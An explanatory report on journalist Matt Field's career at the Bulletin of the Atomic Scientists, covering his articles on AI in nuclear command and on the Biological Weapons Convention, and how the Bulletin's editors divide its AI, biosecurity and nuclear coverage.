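# Matt Field's career: from news producer to editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

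## What Field's author biography says about his career

Matt Field is a journalist and an associate editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publication on man-made threats to humanity. Before joining it in 2018, he worked in television news and reported for print outlets in the United States. The main source for those earlier years is his four-sentence author biography on the Bulletin's website.

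### The Bulletin

Scientists started the Bulletin in 1945, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In its statement *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin credits its founding to Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) dated its founding to 10 December 1945 in a December newsletter. According to *About us*, a page on the Bulletin's website, the founders wanted other scientists to help shape national and international policy, and they wanted the public to understand what the bombings meant. They also expected the bomb to be only the first of many dangerous products of modern science, which helps to explain why a publication about atomic weapons now covers much else.

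The Bulletin began as a mimeographed newsletter and grew into a magazine, which now comes out every two months alongside a free website. Its three main areas are nuclear risk, climate change and "disruptive technologies", its name for new technologies that may cause great harm, including AI. The website's menu also lists biosecurity, the prevention of harm from dangerous organisms released by accident or used as weapons. Outside experts write many of the articles, and a small staff of journalists edits and reports alongside them. The Bulletin is a nonprofit funded mostly by grants and donations. In 2018, the year Field arrived, foundation grants made up 51% of its operating revenue, donors contributed another 32%, and the magazine brought in 11%.

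Most people know the Bulletin for the Doomsday Clock, an image of a clock face on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin introduced the clock, designed by the artist Martyl Langsdorf, in 1947. The experts on its Science and Security Board set the hands each year, after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. They rely on their judgement of the danger rather than a formula. In January 2018 they set the clock at two minutes to midnight. In January 2026 they set it at 85 seconds, the closest to midnight so far, as Salon (2026) reported.

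### Television news

According to the Bulletin's author biography, *Matt Field*, Field used to be a news producer for Japanese public television, where he covered the White House, Congress and presidential campaigns. The biography does not name the broadcaster.

The broadcaster was very probably NHK, the Japan Broadcasting Corporation. The Reuters Institute's *Ichiro Motozawa*, a profile of an NHK journalist, calls NHK "Japan's public television", which is almost the wording of Field's biography. Japan's other big television networks are commercial, so "public" rules them out. NHK also has a bureau in Washington, a few blocks from the White House, where someone could have covered the presidency and Congress for Japanese viewers. Still, this is an inference. A few web searches for both names together found no page connecting Field with NHK, and "for Japanese public television" could describe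 a staff job, a series of contracts, or a post at a company that supplied the broadcaster with reports.

A news producer plans and prepares reports, usually without presenting them. Correspondents in a foreign broadcaster's bureau may be posted there for only a few years. According to *Masaru Takagi* (2023), NHK's biography of its Washington bureau chief at the time, Takagi joined as a reporter in 1995, ran the Manila bureau from 2003 to 2007, and was then a correspondent in Washington until 2010, before returning to lead the bureau. A producer who already knows the city would be useful to correspondents who move that often, though the biography doesn't describe how the bureau divides its work.

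An NHK interview from March 2026 shows the kind of report such a bureau has to put together. Before a summit between President Trump and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, NHK interviewed Bruce Andrews, a former US deputy secretary of commerce. *Japan US summit attention on President Trump's remarks* (2026), from Andrews's firm, Covington, describes the segment. Andrews said that two weeks earlier he would have put economic matters first, but that tension in the Middle East had since pushed security up the agenda. Producers commonly do much of the work for a report of this kind, which requires noticing that the story has changed, finding a guest who can explain it, preparing the questions and getting the answers ready for viewers in Japan.

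The job can also involve a good deal of reporting. Jeongyoon Han is a field producer at NPR, the American public radio network, and Indiana Public Media's *Jeongyoon Han* (2025) briefly describes her work on the 2024 presidential election. She does research, produces the network's politics podcast and writes its election briefing books, and she has travelled to the first primary and to swing states. NPR makes radio for Americans, so her job is only loosely comparable to one at a Japanese television bureau. Field's biography gives only his job title and three things he covered, so he may have travelled with campaigns or spent most of his time arranging interviews from a desk.

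A news producer's work is hard to trace because, unlike a newspaper reporter with a byline, a producer may get no public credit, particularly on short reports broadcast in another language. So the lack of a page tying Field to NHK is weak evidence against the connection.

### Print reporting and degree

Field has also reported for print outlets in the Midwest and on the East Coast, according to the biography, which doesn't give their names or number. "Print outlets" could mean daily newspapers, local weeklies or magazines. He may have done this work before his television job, after it, or both. The television job comes first in the text, but the sentence about print begins "He has also", which doesn't establish the order.

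Old bylines could settle some of this, but Matt Field is not a rare name, so an article signed "Matt Field" in an Ohio or New Jersey newspaper would not be enough to identify him. Confirming that he wrote it would take further evidence, such as a staff note that mentions Northwestern or a later profile that mentions the Bulletin.

The most specific item in the biography is Field's master's in journalism from Northwestern University. The biography omits the year, so it is unclear whether he earned the degree before his first reporting job or returned to university after some years of work.

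### When he joined

The biography has no starting date for his present job either. The best evidence is the Bulletin's *Annual Report 2018*, which pictures Field, Thomas Gaulkin, Delilah Marto, Halley Posner and Gayle Spinazze under the heading "New staff clock in". According to a note on the same page, the Bulletin hired new editors that year, along with communications, fundraising and administrative staff. Of the five, only Field and Gaulkin have "editor" in their titles in the staff list at the back, which fits the plural "editors" in the note.

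The report's note about new staff is explicitly about 2018, so it should not include anyone who arrived after New Year, even though the report came out in 2019 (it includes the Clock announcement of January 2019). Other pages confirm 2018 as the starting year for three of the four people listed with Field. *Thomas Gaulkin*, the Bulletin's author biography of Field's colleague, gives 2018 as the year he joined. Sinclaire (2018), a staff notice by the Bulletin's communications director Janice Sinclaire, has Marto and Spinazze starting in May.

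The month Field joined is harder to establish. In a notice dated 15 May 2018, Sinclaire welcomed three people hired that spring, but not Field. He may already have been hired by then, because Sinclaire was writing about the Chicago offices and he may have worked elsewhere. Her third newcomer, Michael Harrison, who ran an arts project, is missing from the annual report's photographs, so neither list is complete. The Bulletin's headlines about itself from the last months of 2018, on its *What's new at the Bulletin* page, include one about California's governor, Jerry Brown, becoming executive chair, but none about Field.

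Field's early work helps only a little in dating his start at the Bulletin. Two pieces with his byline, one on Google's plans for a search engine in China and one on people who fight fake news, appear on the Bulletin's *Multimedia* page just above recordings of its November 2018 annual dinner. The list seems to run from newest to oldest, since a conversation about that summer's North Korea summit is further down. If so, both pieces date from around the time of the dinner or later, which would fit a start at almost any point in 2018.

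Field arrived while the Bulletin was growing. Its operating expenses rose from about $2.15 million in 2017 to $2.57 million in 2018, and Rachel Bronson, then its president, explained in the annual report that she had set aside grant money from 2017 partly to pay for more staff. The organization was still small, with 16 people on its staff list, including advisers and a consultant. Only five were editors of any kind.

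The starting year also limits what Field could have covered for television. If he left that job by 2018, the last presidential election he could have covered for Japanese viewers was in 2016, and any reporting on the Trump White House would have come from its first two years. The plural "campaigns" does not prove that he covered more than one election, because a single election has several campaigns.

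### How far to trust the biography

The biography is an employer's account of its own employee. The Bulletin knows firsthand that Field works there, but the rest probably came from him, either directly or through his job application. There is no particular reason to doubt any of it. Northwestern could confirm or deny the degree, so inventing it would be foolish, and a background in political news is ordinary for an editor at a publication about public policy. But no independent source for his television or print work has turned up so far.

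The gaps in Field's biography probably mean little. People's World's *John Krzyzaniak*, a note on another Bulletin associate editor, follows nearly the same pattern of present post, previous job and master's degree. But it also includes his former employer's name and a sentence on his main interests, arms control and the Persian-speaking world. Gaulkin's note includes a starting year. The Bulletin evidently leaves such details to whoever writes the note, so Field's may omit a broadcaster's name and a subject area simply for brevity.

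A bigger problem is that the note is undated and may be old. It was on the website in September 2026, and it was at least correct that Field still wrote for the Bulletin that year. In late April, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) used the social network Bluesky to promote a new article of his. But his degree and earlier jobs don't show when the note was written, and an associate editor can have many different duties. Field could have taken on a new subject several years ago without anyone needing to update the note.

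## What his articles show about his subjects and views

Field's signed articles suggest that his subject changed. In his first years at the Bulletin he wrote mainly about technology, including two articles in 2019 on AI and nuclear weapons. By March 2023 he was covering the treaty that bans biological weapons. His articles show that he was clearly sceptical of a proposal to let AI launch American nuclear missiles, but he didn't take a general position on the risks of AI in any of them.

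### From technology to biosecurity

Few of his articles have firm dates. The best evidence that he covered the internet and disinformation is his pieces on Google's Chinese search engine and on fake news, apparently from around the end of 2018. The articles on AI and nuclear weapons date from August and December 2019, and the one on the bioweapons treaty from 6 March 2023. His focus probably shifted toward biology at some point in the three years or so between December 2019 and March 2023. The most likely explanation seems to be the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in that period and would have given any journalist at the Bulletin a reason to spend more time on biology, but this is a guess.

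The Bulletin's lists of articles contain ten entries with his byline, though some are probably repeats and one or two may be the articles just mentioned. The lists give authors and subject headings but no titles or dates, so a count by year isn't possible. Seven of the ten are under disruptive technologies, three under a nuclear heading and two under biosecurity, with some under more than one. On one Bulletin page he also has an article under "Technology and Security". His nuclear coverage probably went beyond AI, since the Bulletin lists one of his articles with others on Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo, and files another under "Hiroshima & Nagasaki".

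These headings are a rough guide at best. Judging by its web address, the Bulletin's biosecurity page is part of the disruptive technologies section, so an article under disruptive technologies could be about a virus. One of Field's articles is under both headings. The seven-to-two count probably overstates how much of his work was about computers and weapons.

Two of the entries can be roughly dated. One, in the Bulletin's disruptive technologies coverage, has a tag that suggests it is from 2021. If so, Field was still writing about technology a year into the pandemic. The other, listed only under biosecurity, was on a Bulletin section page by April 2024. Six of the 11 articles on that page were about biosecurity, so his move toward biosecurity may partly reflect a change in what the Bulletin was publishing.

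There is less evidence that he covered autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The Bulletin credits him with an illustration, based partly on other people's photographs, that seems to accompany an article about a senior US Army official's views on AI weapons. He may also have written the article, but the credit doesn't establish that.

### The proposal for an American "Dead Hand"

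*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), published on 30 August 2019, is the fullest example of his work on AI. It reports on a proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence. They had argued in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that the United States might need an AI system able to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its nuclear forces.

Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and weapons that use AI would leave American leaders less time to respond to an attack. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the United States could still retaliate, and they thought that belief was weakening. In their view, an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" would be fast enough to restore it.

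They also offered three alternatives: the United States could improve its ability to strike back after an attack, attack first when warned that an enemy was preparing to strike, or station nuclear weapons near its adversaries' borders in the hope of forcing them into arms control talks. Field wrote that they "clearly appear to favor" the AI system.

The name "Dead Hand" comes from a Soviet system formally called Perimeter. In Field's account, Perimeter would act if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion and found that the military leadership no longer existed. Three officers in a bunker would then launch small rockets, which would fly across the country and set off the remaining Soviet missiles. Lowther and McGiffin wanted their system to choose a response based on its own assessment of an incoming threat. Field ends by saying, evidently with irony, that the American version "would be better"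 because it wouldn't necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation before launching.

Field raises some of the article's objections himself. He cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a warning of five incoming missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm. Field writes that it is "at the least, uncertain" whether an AI would have made the same choice. His caution is appropriate, since a single lucky case couldn't support a much stronger claim.

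He then discusses automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems. In one study he describes, pilots said they wouldn't believe an automatic warning of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator, they believed the warning with no other evidence, and afterwards they told the experimenters that there had been some.

The main expert in the article is Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who was also a Bulletin columnist. Horowitz told Field that the Petrov of the future might not use his judgement, "or that there is no Petrov". The first problem is automation bias, which matters if a person still has to approve the launch. The second is a system that launches by itself, with nobody to catch its mistakes. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, as Field describes it, is closer to the second, so the study of pilots is less directly relevant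 to it than Petrov's story.

Horowitz and Field also both point to a shortage of data. Developers usually train AI systems on very many examples, but no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another. They would have to train an early-warning system on simulations, and errors in those simulations could make its assessments wrong.

The article's central disagreement is over whether the United States needs such a system. Horowitz thought the government wouldn't build one, because it was confident that enough American weapons would survive an attack to strike back. If enough would survive, losing a few minutes matters much less. Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first. They also worried that an attack could stop the United States from commanding its forces. Horowitz's point doesn't fully address that worry, because surviving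 missiles are of little use if nobody is left to order their launch. The Soviet system was meant to solve that problem.

The Bulletin labelled the piece "Article", and most of it is reporting, but it is hardly neutral. Field compares the proposal to handing nuclear weapons to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and calls its similarities to the Soviet system "eerie". He seems to have interviewed only Horowitz. He apparently drew Lowther and McGiffin's argument from their own article, and he quotes no independent expert who agreed with them. He does quote Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College, who had called the Soviet leaders behind Dead Hand "just that crazy".

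The article's page carries no correction, but Rob Goldston disputed its account of Perimeter in a reader comment. As he understood it, the system would pass launch authority to local commanders, not launch an attack automatically. Field had included the three officers and called the system "semiautomated", so the two accounts are closer than the comment suggests, though they still differ on who would make the final decision.

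Futurism's *Doomsday Machine*, a short item on a technology news site, attributed the point about data to Field rather than Horowitz. That is defensible, because Field makes the point in his own voice before he quotes Horowitz. But other claims in Field's article are Horowitz's alone, such as the prediction that Washington wouldn't build the system.

AI has improved enormously since 2019, but it still has no records of real nuclear missile attacks to learn from. The two largest powers have also moved away from what Lowther and McGiffin wanted. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and recommends extending the agreement to every nuclear-armed state. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said this was the one subject on which countries have something like international regulation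 of AI, and that, as far as anyone knew, President Trump had not rescinded the agreement. However, it covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states and doesn't rule out AI in other parts of nuclear command, such as early warning.

### AI in new nuclear weapons

Field returned to the subject that December. In *As the US, China, and Russia build new nuclear weapons systems* (2019), he asked the wider question of how those countries would use AI in the weapons and in the infrastructure that operates them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a working paper that Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) had posted on 11 December, prompted the article. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Paul Scharre worked, was featuring Field's article by 20 December.

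Field describes the paper as a comprehensive analysis of how automation is already used in nuclear command and what could go wrong if countries adopt riskier forms of it. Scharre told him that the team wanted to understand "both the potentially stabilizing and destabilizing effects" of automation. The August article, which was about one extreme proposal, had a less balanced starting point. Some automation could make nuclear weapons safer, for example by giving leaders better information, even if letting a machine decide to launch them would be reckless.

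Field himself links the research to armed forces putting more AI into their non-nuclear weapons while several countries were overhauling their nuclear arsenals. He is explaining why the subject was getting attention, which doesn't commit him to a view on how much AI nuclear forces should use.

Horowitz was the main critic in the August article and an author of the research in the December one. He was an obvious person to ask, since he studied military innovation and already wrote for the Bulletin. But because he was important to both articles, they are not independent evidence of what experts thought in 2019.

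### The ban on biological weapons

In *Can a 1975 bioweapons ban handle today's biothreats?* (2023), Field wrote about the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty's first article covers dangerous organisms and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so on its face it already applies to those made with newer techniques.

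Field quoted Greg Koblentz, a biosecurity expert at George Mason University, who found it worrying that the treaty's members couldn't agree on "relatively simple propositions" confirming that the ban extends to organisms produced or modified with technologies such as genome editing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American nonprofit that Koblentz advises, published his remark the same day. Because the treaty's wording is so broad, his complaint seems to be mainly about its members. If they can't confirm what the text already implies, they are unlikely to agree on harder questions, such as how to verify compliance. Quoting this criticism doesn't show that Field shares it.

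The question in Field's title is still open. The treaty's members have spent four years discussing how to strengthen it, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The members' working group held its second-to-last session in August 2026 and is due to make recommendations in seven areas to a review conference in 2027, which can accept or ignore them.

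The technology has since moved well beyond Koblentz's example. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, report that AI models now outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, and that synthesizing a pathogen can cost less than $100,000. They also argue that AI helps attackers more quickly than defenders, because physical defences take longer to build than software takes to improve. Pappas reported in Scientific American in August 2026 (*Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*) that research on AI-designed biology was outpacing the rules meant to govern it.

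### What he has argued himself

Field's clearest view on AI is his scepticism about letting it launch nuclear weapons, but he conveys this mostly through irony and his choice of experts, and never says outright that governments should ban such use. His articles don't show how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, whether he would slow the technology down, or how he ranks the risk against nuclear war or a pandemic. The Bulletin lists an undated article of his under both "Disruptive Technologies" and "Opinion", so he has written at least one opinion piece on technology, and that would be the best place to look for a fuller statement of his views.

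Field could easily be credited by mistake with the opinions in an article he edited. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that scientists have shown AI can help to produce new viruses, and calls for layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons are more advanced. The Bulletin published this as an opinion article in September 2026 under Steph Guerra's byline. In the data stored with the web page, one entry lists Guerra as the author and another lists Field as the editor. But two more entries, including one that social networks can use for link previews, list Field as the author. A search that relied on those two entries would wrongly count the article as his. Counting bylines would avoid that error, but it would miss his editing and wouldn't show his job title at the time.

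## Who edits the Bulletin's coverage of AI

By January 2026 Field was the Bulletin's biosecurity editor and Sara Goudarzi was its disruptive technologies editor. AI falls mainly under disruptive technologies, so Goudarzi is the closest the Bulletin has to an AI editor. But she doesn't seem to edit all of its articles about AI. Field probably edits some articles on AI and biological weapons, and François Diaz-Maurin, who covers nuclear energy and weapons, probably edits some on AI and nuclear war.

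### Field's title

The best evidence for Field's title is a New Year's Day newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), which twice calls him its "biosecurity editor". One mention introduces his selection of the best biosecurity articles of 2025, many of them about changes that US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had made to public health. The other promotes his interview with epidemiologist Michael Osterholm about whether the United States is ready for another pandemic.

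He had probably held the title for at least a year by then. The Bulletin's *Staff directory* listed an "Editor, Biosecurity" in December 2024. The archived version has job titles without names, so somebody else could have held the post. But Field picked the Bulletin's best biosecurity stories for both 2023 and 2025, so another person is unlikely to have been biosecurity editor in between.

This doesn't match his Bulletin author biography, which in September 2026 still described him as an associate editor, without naming a subject. The simplest explanation is that nobody had updated the biography. The directory lists "Editor, Biosecurity" on a separate line from its two associate editors, which suggests that the Bulletin considered it a different job.

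Goudarzi's titles make this a bit less certain. The Bulletin's *Sara Goudarzi*, her author biography, also called her an associate editor in September 2026, nine months after the newsletter had called her disruptive technologies editor. The 2024 directory lists no disruptive technologies editor, so she was presumably one of its two associate editors. "Associate editor" may be her formal title and "disruptive technologies editor" a description of her work. The same could be true of Field, though the separate line in the directory counts against it.

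An earlier appointment shows that the rank of associate editor reveals little about a person's beat, the subject they regularly cover. Ahmed (2021), in *McKenzie joins the Bulletin as associate editor*, reported that the Bulletin had hired Jessica McKenzie to oversee its climate coverage from 18 October that year. McKenzie had the same rank as Field and Goudarzi and had been managing editor of Civicist, a technology news site, so anyone guessing her beat from her rank and CV might well have said technology.

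No page found so far lists Field as technology editor or disruptive technologies editor. The label could easily have come from the Bulletin's website, which prints section headings such as "Technology and Security" right beside his byline. A hurried reader, or a program that collects names and titles, could mistake such a heading for a job title. Alternatively, a page that has since disappeared may have listed him as technology editor in his first years at the Bulletin, when he wrote mostly about technology. If so, the title was probably out of date by the end of 2023.

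### How the editors divide their subjects

The earliest dated sign of Goudarzi covering disruptive technologies is a newsletter of 1 January 2024, in which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) promoted her review of the year's disruptive technologies coverage and Field's review of its biosecurity coverage. Both reviews covered AI. According to the summary of Goudarzi's review, AI had filled much of the Bulletin's website in 2023. Field's selection included stories on whether AI could help bioterrorists.

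It is unclear when she took on the subject, because no announcement of her appointment has been found. Someone who reviews a year of coverage has usually worked on it for much of that year, so she probably started in 2023 or earlier. The dates of Field's own articles fit a handover from him between 2021 and March 2023, but they also fit a period in which both covered technology.

Goudarzi called herself the Bulletin's "Disruptive tech editor" in November 2025 on her Bluesky profile, *Sara Goudarzi*. An undated post pinned to the top of the profile has the plainest account of who covers what. For people with tips and story ideas, it lists Goudarzi for disruptive technologies, Field for biosecurity and health, and Diaz-Maurin for nuclear energy and weapons. Part of the post seems to be a quotation from whoever covers climate, since it refers to Goudarzi as a colleague and is addressed to people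 whose field isn't climate or the environment.

The post is useful evidence because a wrong name in it would have sent story ideas to the wrong person. But it doesn't list AI separately, so an expert who wanted to write about AI and new viruses could reasonably have approached either Goudarzi or Field.

### Where articles on AI go

Page records, the data stored with each page of the website, help to show what happens in such cases.

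Field is listed as the editor of Guerra's September 2026 article on AI-enabled bioweapons, which appears only in the biosecurity section, though "AI" is one of its tags. Guerra thinks there is still time to build defences against such weapons, and a photo caption adds that the ability to respond rapidly to outbreaks may itself deter an attack.

Diaz-Maurin is listed as the editor of an article from the following month, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026). Slovic and Lin argue that today's AI could help cause a nuclear war even with people nominally in charge. It could give leaders false or confusing information, or more than they can digest, and so worsen existing weaknesses in human judgement. They want institutional safeguards to protect leaders from their worst impulses. The Bulletin put the article under nuclear weapons, not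 under AI or disruptive technologies.

The weakness that Slovic and Lin discuss most is "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win, or end sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. In one group, 31.6% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, while 27.6% of another group supported one that would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%.

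The participants had accurate casualty figures throughout, so giving leaders better information wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The experiment is good evidence that people weigh mass deaths badly. But it involved members of the public and no AI, so it is much weaker evidence about what AI would add in a real crisis.

Both articles fit a rule in which the Bulletin chooses the editor by the type of danger, so a piece about AI and germs goes to a biosecurity editor and a piece about AI and warheads goes to a nuclear editor. Under this rule, Field's own 2019 articles on AI and nuclear weapons would now go to Diaz-Maurin. Two articles can't establish a rule, though, and the website's headings don't always follow it. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports from a meeting at the Vatican where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders warned that AI and nuclear weapons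 together were eroding human control over existential decisions. The Bulletin put that report under AI and disruptive technologies as well as two nuclear headings, but lists Diaz-Maurin as its editor.

No comparable record has turned up for Goudarzi, so the case that she edits most other AI articles depends on her title and subject. The closest example is from October 2025, when she shared on Bluesky Jeremy Hsu's first article for the Bulletin. It was about how a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners, could hurt AI startups. She may have edited it, but she also shared Bulletin articles on climate and nuclear weapons, so her post is weak evidence that she did.

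She writes about AI herself. *Sara Goudarzi* (2026), her author page on the left-wing news site People's World, lists her October article "How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business". The article is about the attention that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon had warned that people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Slovic and Lin open with the same warning. Goudarzi's title suggests that she considers such fears poorly founded and convenient for the companies. But editors often write headlines, and her own opinion wouldn't determine what she accepts from other authors.

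### Errors in the page records

The link preview for Guerra's article wrongly credits Field as the author. Other records contain the same mistake, so it looks like a fault in how the website fills in its previews.

The most revealing case is *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026), a call for applications that the Bulletin published on 5 August 2026. The page lists John Mecklin as the author, but the record lists Sarah Starkey as editor and the preview lists her as the writer. Starkey, the Bulletin's brand manager, joined in March 2021 as its social media and analytics coordinator (Bulletin, *Sarah Starkey*). Mecklin had been editor in chief since 2014, and it is hard to believe that his brand manager edited his work.

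| Article | Byline on the page | "Editor" in the record | "Written by" in the preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerra | Steph Guerra | Matt Field | Matt Field |
| Slovic and Lin | Paul Slovic, Herbert Lin | François Diaz-Maurin | François Diaz-Maurin |
| Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin | François Diaz-Maurin, John Mecklin | François Diaz-Maurin | François Diaz-Maurin |
| Mecklin | John Mecklin | Sarah Starkey | Sarah Starkey |

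In all four records, the preview gives the same name as the editor entry, probably because both show whose account created the page. Other details also suggest that the "editor" is whoever assembled the page. Starkey also drew the illustration for the call, Diaz-Maurin made the one for Slovic and Lin's article, and Diaz-Maurin is listed as editor of an article he co-wrote.

So the editor entry is weaker evidence than it looks. It is probably still right for Guerra's article, because Field was already biosecurity editor and the person who edits an article at a small publication often puts it online too. The same reasoning applies to Diaz-Maurin and the article by Slovic and Lin. The byline under the headline is the reliable evidence of authorship.

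### Biosecurity and technology at the Bulletin

The boundary between Field's subject and Goudarzi's has moved, which may be why biosecurity's web address is still under disruptive technologies. Mecklin (2025) writes in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* that when he arrived in 2011, the Bulletin covered nuclear, climate and biosecurity, and that biosecurity "eventually morphed into disruptive technologies". He saw the new name as an opening for AI, which had interested him since about 2006. By December 2025 he counted four areas, with "biological threats" separate from "other disruptive technologies".

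The word "other" implies that the Bulletin still classes biology as a disruptive technology. Field's move from technology to biosecurity may therefore have been a smaller change than it seems, since the Bulletin officially treated the two as one subject for some years.

The Bulletin recruits editorial fellows, outside experts who write for it regularly, separately for biosecurity and AI. Spinazze (2023), in *Become a 2024 Bulletin Editorial Fellow*, invited applications for one fellow each in nuclear risk, in biosafety and biosecurity, and in AI. Each would write four pieces a year, at $750 apiece, with help from "a designated editor". The 2026 call sought fellows in biosecurity and in "disruptive technology/AI". Neither call names the editors, but a biosecurity fellow would presumably work with Field and an AI fellow with Goudarzi.

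The Bulletin also has a year-long AI project that may have its own editing arrangements. Mecklin said the project includes major investigative reporting and has significant funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but he didn't say who edits it. The project is probably *The AI Power Trip*, which the Bulletin announced in October 2025 as a study of how AI developers are gaining control over government, information, energy and the military.

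### The new editor in chief

In August 2026 the Bulletin appointed Sharon Weinberger to succeed Mecklin as editor in chief. Columbia Journalism Review's *I'm an optimist at heart*, an interview from that November, describes her as a longtime national security reporter. Her latest book, *Valley of Death*, is about Silicon Valley companies that build military technology outside the Pentagon's control, and she expects more conflicts between them and the Pentagon. AI is important to that story, so she may take a closer interest in the Bulletin's AI coverage than her job requires. She could also divide subjects among the editors differently, though there was no public sign of this by late November.

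Around the same time, the Bulletin announced on its *What's new at the Bulletin* page that Rambo Talabong and Nick Horowitz had joined and that Michelle Dover had become a senior fellow. The headlines don't include Talabong's or Horowitz's job, so either might work on AI. Herbert Lin, Slovic's co-author, also joined the Science and Security Board.

The most recent dated description of Goudarzi, on a People's World page from October 2026, still lists her as an associate editor at the Bulletin. No announcement has been found that she, Field or Diaz-Maurin has left or moved to another subject.
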